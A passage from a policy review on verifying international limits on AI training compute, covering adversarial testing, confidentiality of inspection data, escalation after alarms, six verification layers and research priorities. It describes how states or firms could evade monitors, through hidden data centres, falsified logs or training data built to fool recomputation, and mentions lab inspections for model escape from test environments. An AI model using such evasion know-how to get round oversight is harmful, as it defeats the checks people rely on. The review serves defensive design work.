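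An independent team also has to attack the method enough times. If thirty attacks all fail, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten such attacks would succeed. The result covers only attacks like those the team tried, so a state with a new idea might succeed much more often. Publishing the design would let more experts look for weaknesses but would also help evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public review and keeping others secret, so that an evader has to worry about checks it doesn't know of.

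Some problems appear only on a large cluster. A network tap on a server might have to handle 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. In a test on one server, engineers could add more drives. The 25,000-chip cluster from the opening example would need 3,125 taps if each server held eight chips, and together they would collect about 27 million terabytes a day, so the taps would have to keep only samples or hashes. A test in which the verifier could examine all the traffic would therefore be weak evidence of how the full system would perform.

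### What the checks reveal

A method can detect violations reliably and still be unacceptable because of what else it reveals. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the inspecting state could exploit in a war.

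The problem is worse for some technologies than others. The article in War on the Rocks describes how Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and visible from outside. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspecting it may reveal commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An AI data centre partly resembles both, because it is a large industrial site but may serve customers, researchers and the military on the same chips.

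To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the host country could mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security work.

One safeguard is to limit how much information leaves the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could return only a yes or a no, which is one bit. Checking 300 training segments would then release 300 bits, far too few to smuggle out a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16-bit precision. But a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm, so a test that returned detailed error reports would need more scrutiny.

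Counting the bits in each report does not capture everything the reports could reveal together. War on the Rocks warns that a series of seemingly harmless reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Better analysis makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes secrets easier to infer, so a state has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from reports stored today.

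Reporting less would reduce this problem but bring back the uncertainty. Reporting monthly instead of daily would reveal less about a site's schedule, but a violator could then train for up to a month, a third of a 90-day run, before the figures showed anything. The article relies on reasoning and history, not measurements from AI data centres, so it gives a good reason to measure the effect but does not establish how large it would be.

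A direct test of confidentiality would give an independent team everything the verifier would receive and ask it to work out the operator's models, customers and schedule, first from that material alone and then with public information added. No such test has been reported for any method in the table. Zero-knowledge proofs have the strongest theoretical protection for a model's parameters, but they do not hide when the operator produced each proof. Raw recordings of a chip's current would probably do badly, because they can reveal a model's design.

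The article also proposes letting the inspected party confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, so that the party does not have to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they saw. *A system overview* describes a design along these lines, in which the verifier receives only hashes and a result in an agreed format. The article acknowledges that the ability of any such system to protect secrets from a hostile state is still conjecture.

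### What follows an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the parties have agreed on what to do about it. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses, each more costly than the last:

- The verifier asks for an explanation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle these requests, as in some arms control agreements.
- It investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by repeating more training segments or interviewing more staff.
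- It asks for access that the agreement would not normally allow, such as letting people read the operator's code.
- It demands that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
- The other parties impose a partial penalty even though the evidence is still inconclusive.

The last response is meant to stop a state from dividing a serious violation into many ambiguous ones. It also means occasionally punishing an innocent party, so the penalty would have to be small or easy to reverse.

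False alarms make the steps that follow a flag expensive. If all 22 flagged sites in the earlier example had 25,000 H100s each, switching them off for a week would waste about $166 million in computing at $1.80 per chip-hour, and compliant operators would bear about $151 million of that. A second check before any shutdown would avoid most of this cost.

Responding too slowly is also a risk. If the first three responses took a month each, a 90-day training run would be over before the verifier could demand a shutdown. The agreement therefore needs deadlines as well as a list of responses. It also needs a rule for deciding who is responsible when a company, its cloud provider and its government blame one another. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international verifier does, so failing to report one could count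 as evidence that it was involved.

*A system overview* warns against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Domestic regulators are better placed to avoid this mistake because they can usually demand documents before imposing a penalty, as the European Commission can. States would have to negotiate an equivalent power, and no AI agreement yet has a tested one.

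### Six layers of verification

Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully implemented, cover all four verification subgoals by itself. These subgoals range from checking declared work to ruling out hidden sites.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log and sign what they run | Needs more secure designs and perhaps new chips | The state cannot alter the chips unnoticed |
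| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment | The verifier can read the traffic and no link bypasses the taps |
| Physical sensors with recomputation | Trusted machines repeat declared work, and sensors show whether it accounts for the chips' time | Has unsolved technical problems | The expected computing speed is known fairly precisely |
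| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start with little preparation | Someone who knows is willing to report |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start with little preparation | Not everyone can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence themselves | Already exists | The agencies can penetrate the secret project |

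The layers that rely on people are available first. Devices added to servers would take one to four years, and new chip designs two to nearly eight, according to the estimates given earlier. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years.

Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which employees would regularly visit a building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could say whether the parts of the declaration about their own work were true, without the verifier seeing those parts.

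The layers can also protect one another. A state that wanted to build a back door into a chip would need people to design it and get it into production. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said many people in the company would normally know about such a change. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to identify most of those with the skills to help.

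Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance even when another state is determined to cheat. They base this mainly on having outlined a plausible defence against every evasion tactic they identified. This is an argument about design rather than a test result, and their working paper has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

The conclusion also applies only to violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A smaller run could go undetected because of measurement errors. The inspected state would have to admit inspectors, let its employees talk to them and allow devices into its data centres. A state might agree to all this to get the other side to comply, but if it refused, the verifier would have little to rely on beyond its own intelligence agencies.

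The six layers are probably not fully independent. Network taps and physical sensors both need trusted machines to analyse the results, so a flaw in those machines could disable both layers. The three layers that rely on people would all be weak against a small, loyal team. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, six independent layers would detect 98 per cent of violations. If the three personnel layers always failed together, and the taps and sensors always failed as a pair, the six layers would be equivalent to three independent ones and would detect 88 per cent.

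Verification that relies on personnel, such as whistleblowers, could also become weaker as AI systems take over more research. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, all models from 2024 or earlier. A secret project that needed only a few dozen people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. People would probably still have to build and maintain its data centres, but they might not know what the chips were used for.

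### Is anything ready for a US-China agreement?

*A system overview* gives the most optimistic timeline, aiming for installation within weeks or months. The author expects the design to improve through criticism on paper before anyone tries to defeat a working version in a laboratory, so the design has not reached the fourth step of the acceptance procedure. The schedule covers only the time states would need to install a finished system, not the time needed to find out whether it works.

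*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment. Scher and Thiergart also think that verification is probably feasible, even if states need it very soon, because inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But they expect the vast majority of the methods they examined to need years of research first.

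Jeremie Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI, is more sceptical. His company wrote a risk assessment commissioned by the US government. In an interview with Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, Harris rules out a formal treaty because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to lead instead to an emergency deal between the American and Chinese presidents. The United States would then have to be sure that China had stopped, and he says the technology to confirm this with confidence does not exist today.

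Harris's judgement is compatible with the claim that states could build a good system in a few years. The difference matters most if the emergency comes before that system is ready. In that case, both countries might agree to a simpler rule than a compute threshold, such as switching off their large clusters. Inspectors and power meters could confirm that the known clusters were off without having to distinguish training from inference. Hidden sites would remain a problem, and a shutdown would be far more expensive than a limit on large runs. Existing methods are therefore closer to supporting a short, complete halt at known sites than a lasting limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs.

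Other critics doubt that better technology would help. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours an agreement because it intends to cheat. They expect that American companies would mostly obey the rules, because US courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

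The argument is strong against an agreement that relies on each state to police itself, but weaker against one with inspections, since verification is meant to remove the need to assume that the other side is honest. The Versailles comparison still points to a limit of verification. Germany was rearming openly by 1935, so better detection alone would not have saved the treaty. Even when a verifier reports a violation, other states have to be willing to respond.

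War on the Rocks treats the remaining uncertainty as a political choice, as it was in 1963. Its example is an agreement that allows large training runs if states declare them in advance and accept monitoring. This would warn each side of what the other was doing without limiting either. Both might want that if they expected any lead to be temporary. A state that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring was.

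The purpose of an agreement also affects how many missed violations the parties can tolerate. Detecting 80 per cent of undeclared runs might be acceptable under a warning agreement but far too little under a strict cap. Under a warning agreement, both sides can keep training, so a missed run leaves the other side less time to prepare. Under a strict cap, the complying state has given up large runs of its own, and one missed run could put it behind.

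## Which problems to solve first

No method has passed all eight steps of the acceptance procedure, and few people are working on any of them. Which problem deserves the most effort depends on whom the verifier is checking. To check honest domestic reports, the verifier most needs a counting standard. To check a firm that cheats, it most needs records that an auditor can rely on, and to check a limit between rival states, it most needs a chip inventory.

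### What researchers have asked for

Baker and colleagues list eleven open problems in the three verification layers that rely on devices. Some were discussed earlier, such as predicting the best utilisation a workload could achieve. Others include building small computing clusters that both sides can guard and detecting training data designed to fool recomputation. They also say every layer needs research funding, pilot programmes and independent teams to attack it. They don't rank the problems, and they leave out whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, partly because their research is unclassified.

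Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and suggest who should do the work. They wrote it for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. The institute reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. More than 100 people attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*, but many of them may work mostly on other things. No organisation has a mandate to make sure the technology is ready if governments need it soon.

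The institute mainly proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The consortium would set goals, give grants and provide test hardware. The hardware would be shared because a single rack of current AI chips can cost more than $3 million. The consortium would also offer small prizes for problems with a clear goal, such as workload classification or faster cryptographic proofs. A larger "adversarial grand challenge" would give each team a mock agreement to follow and a computing cluster that draws, for example, less than a megawatt. Teams would win money for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it.

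Such a contest could supply the error rates that most methods lack. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a one-megawatt cluster holds about 700 chips and would take 13 days to produce the 216,000 chip-hours in the earlier false-alarm example. It would not reveal problems that appear only in clusters of 25,000 chips.

The other recommendations cover later stages of the work. The consortium would build a pilot data centre to show that the components work together at an acceptable cost, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, would pay for prototypes, as it once did for detecting nuclear tests. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would also look for undeclared computing clusters in other countries without those countries' help.

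*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review posted on LessWrong by David (in Somerville) on 1 December 2026, agrees that the tools are not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research, so the review is better as a guide to the discussion than as evidence. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. The Institute for Progress similarly argues that without targeted verification, "pacing" AI could mean pausing it.

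The clearest disagreement is over whether to verify inference or training first. *AI 2040* proposes starting with inference, by proving that chips run only permitted models, and verifying training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into verifying inference. Verifying inference could support a complete pause on training, whereas verifying training is harder but would let some training continue under a limit.

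Lui's warning seems right for a compute threshold, because inference checks do not measure training compute. They would still help indirectly, since the more chip time a verifier can attribute to permitted inference, the less is left for a hidden training run.

Several researchers also complain that nobody is coordinating the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* attributes slow progress partly to the lack of a shared vision. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop in Berkeley, calls verification "an orphaned problem" because the people able to solve it have not agreed on the next steps or on who should take them. The proposed consortium would address this lack of coordination if the companies joined.

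Neither Baker and colleagues' list nor the institute's verification recommendations include a counting standard. Verification researchers usually take the rule as given and ask how to check compliance with it. But a sensor can't determine whether synthetic data counts under California's law. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons from nuclear arms control, Panda (2026) calls definitions critical and advises doing the technical work before a political opportunity appears.

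### Where the money goes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, offered $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* lists some of Tallinn's priorities, including certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs and hardware that can report on itself or shut down. The round also covered many unrelated subjects, so its size does not show how much went to verification.

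In October, a separate prize of $5 million to $20 million was set up for AI laboratories that help to inspect one another. The blogger Zvi attributes it to the same fund, while *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, names SFC as the organiser. Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more, apparently at one dollar for every two from other funders, so the total would reach $20 million if they gave $10 million.

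Each inspection involves an independent supervisor, the laboratory under inspection and a rival laboratory that works for the supervisor as a contractor. The inspections cover dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft or escape from a test environment, rather than training compute. They could still provide practice in letting a competitor look closely without giving away secrets, a problem that compute verification shares.

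Much of the other funding supports the testing of models. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test models and to strengthen the institutions that use the results. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a proposed US law under which CAISI would license independent auditors and every frontier developer would have to hire one. Those auditors would assess how a company handles catastrophic risks, but they might never ask how many chip-hours it used.

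Milton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that verification tools would also help countries control advanced AI and spread its use safely. Milton works in the field and so has an interest in the funding, but the point matters for deciding what to fund, because a tool with other uses is worth building even if no treaty follows.

### Comparing the eight problems

The table compares eight problems on four questions. The second column gives the number of other problems whose solutions a verifier could not rely on until the problem in that row is solved. The entries and the rankings below are this report's own judgement, not a consensus in the field.

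| Problem | Other problems that wait on it | Time to a usable result | Useful without a treaty? | Is anyone paid to solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting standard that covers post-training | 2: records, unexplained capacity | Months, then regular revision | Yes, for existing laws | Partly, by regulators and industry |
| Audit-grade records | 2: recomputation, unexplained capacity | Months | Yes, for audits | Little dedicated funding |
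| Chip inventory | 1: unexplained capacity | Months for new chips, years for old ones | Yes, for export controls | Yes, including at Nvidia |
| Bound on unexplained capacity | 0 | Years | Somewhat, for suspicious firms | A few researchers |
| Recomputation at cluster scale | 1: unexplained capacity | Years for training, less for inference | Somewhat, for audits | A few firms and researchers |
| Tamper-evident verifier hardware | 3: recomputation, unexplained capacity, secrets | 1–4 years for added devices | Somewhat, for export controls | Yes, on a small scale |
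| Measurement that protects secrets | 2: recomputation, unexplained capacity | Years | Yes, for outside evaluations | Partly, for testing models |
| Adversarial trials with published error rates | 5: all except the standard and the records | Months on a small cluster, years on a large one | Yes, for regulators and buyers | One government-funded test in Europe |

The counts for hardware and secrets assume that the two sides are rival states. A domestic regulator can often rely on legal powers instead.

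Setting a bound on unexplained capacity depends on solving all seven other problems, although none of them depends on it. The verifier needs a rule for counting declared work, records of that work, proof that the records are true and a count of the chips. It also needs instruments that the operator has not altered, will allow inside and has not found a way to defeat. The bound is therefore the hardest problem to finish and a poor choice for all the early funding.

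Some rules need a tighter bound than others. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes accounting for more than 95 per cent of computation, so that developers could secretly use at most 5 per cent to generate text for reinforcement learning. It estimates that aggressive measures of this kind could delay progress by at least a year if governments acted early enough. A bound of 5 per cent may therefore be enough to slow AI development, although it was too loose to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP at the 100,000-chip site described earlier.

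Records have a similar limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing in chip-hours and publish how much goes to research on more capable models. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that ordinary logs would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but they estimate, without a trial, that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That error would hardly matter when checking a fall from 66 to 20 per cent, but if it meant 6 per cent of all computation at the 100,000-chip site, it would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

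Some verifier hardware could appear quickly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* expects a demonstration of its network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The table gives a longer time because producing a device that has survived attack takes much more work than a demonstration.

The cryptography inside such devices may also need to change. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in December, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Devices with permanent signing keys could become obsolete soon after installation, so engineers should make the keys and algorithms replaceable.

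Methods for protecting secrets have advanced furthest in model testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a protected environment that kept the test questions and the model's parameters secret. But Google supplied the environment, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept that.

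### How the order changes with the aim

| Problem | Accurate domestic reporting | Catching a firm that cheats | Limit between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting standard | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Audit-grade records | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Chip inventory | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Recomputation | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Measurement that protects secrets | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Adversarial trials | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Bound on unexplained capacity | 7 | 5 | 4 |
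| Tamper-evident hardware | 8 | 8 | 3 |

When an honest firm reports the wrong compute total, the cause is an unclear rule or missing figures. A counting standard would clarify the rule and good records would supply the figures, both within months and at little cost. The third priority is an inventory of chips, because it could reveal some that a subsidiary rented and head office forgot. Sensors and sealed devices add little when the regulator can trust the firm's logs.

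An inexpensive experiment could reverse the order of the first two problems. A regulator could give engineers at ten firms the same training logs and the Commission's existing guidelines, then compare the totals they calculate. If the totals agreed to within a few per cent, the definition would not be the main problem and records should come first. The experiment needs no chips, so it would make sense to run it before writing a new standard.

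A firm that cheats may alter its own logs, so records from outside the firm matter more. The inventory moves up to second because it also covers chips the firm owns. The counting standard still matters because a firm could defend a false total in court by citing an ambiguous definition. Adversarial trials move up to fourth because a regulator that accuses a firm based on a sensor reading will have to defend the sensor's error rate.

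Tamper-evident hardware stays last here because a domestic regulator has other powers. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, through the threat of legal action. A blind trial of auditors could change this order. The trial would give auditors genuine invoices along with job logs in which some training runs were falsely labeled "experiments". If the auditors missed most of the false labels, records would be much weaker evidence than they seem, and recomputation should move to the top because it checks the computation itself.

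A verifier checking a rival state doesn't have those legal powers. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes checking a system the verifier controls from checking one someone else operates. The second task has all the technical difficulties of the first, and the verifier also has to decide what to trust.

The chip inventory comes first because a state will cheat where detection is least likely, which in the opening example was at a hidden site. Doubling the 20 per cent chance of finding such a site would double the chance of catching a cheating state that knows the odds, while better checks on declared work would not change it. Delay also makes an inventory harder, since factories keep shipping chips that nobody is tracking.

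Adversarial trials come second because they can show which devices are worth manufacturing before states pay for thousands of them. Hardware comes third, and devices that engineers can add to existing servers have an advantage because they could be ready sooner than new chips. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. On the estimates given earlier, many new chip designs would arrive after then.

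The counting standard and the records rank near the bottom, even though a treaty would need both, because domestic laws are likely to produce them anyway and because a government could forge its own companies' invoices.

Protecting secrets may deserve to rank higher than fifth, because measures that give more assurance can also expose more, a trade-off described in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks). If an independent team could work out a laboratory's research plans from the readings a verifier collects, states would probably refuse the instruments however well they detected cheating. In that case, protecting secrets should come before hardware. Research involving both the United States and China would help establish what each needs to hide. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, is an early example.

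Either of two findings would move the inventory out of first place. The first is a successful frontier-scale training run on ordinary consumer devices, because no registry could cover all of them. The second is good evidence that intelligence agencies can already find hidden AI data centres nearly every time. In the second case, cheating would be easiest inside a known site, so the bound on unexplained capacity would become the most urgent problem, even though it depends on solutions to other problems.
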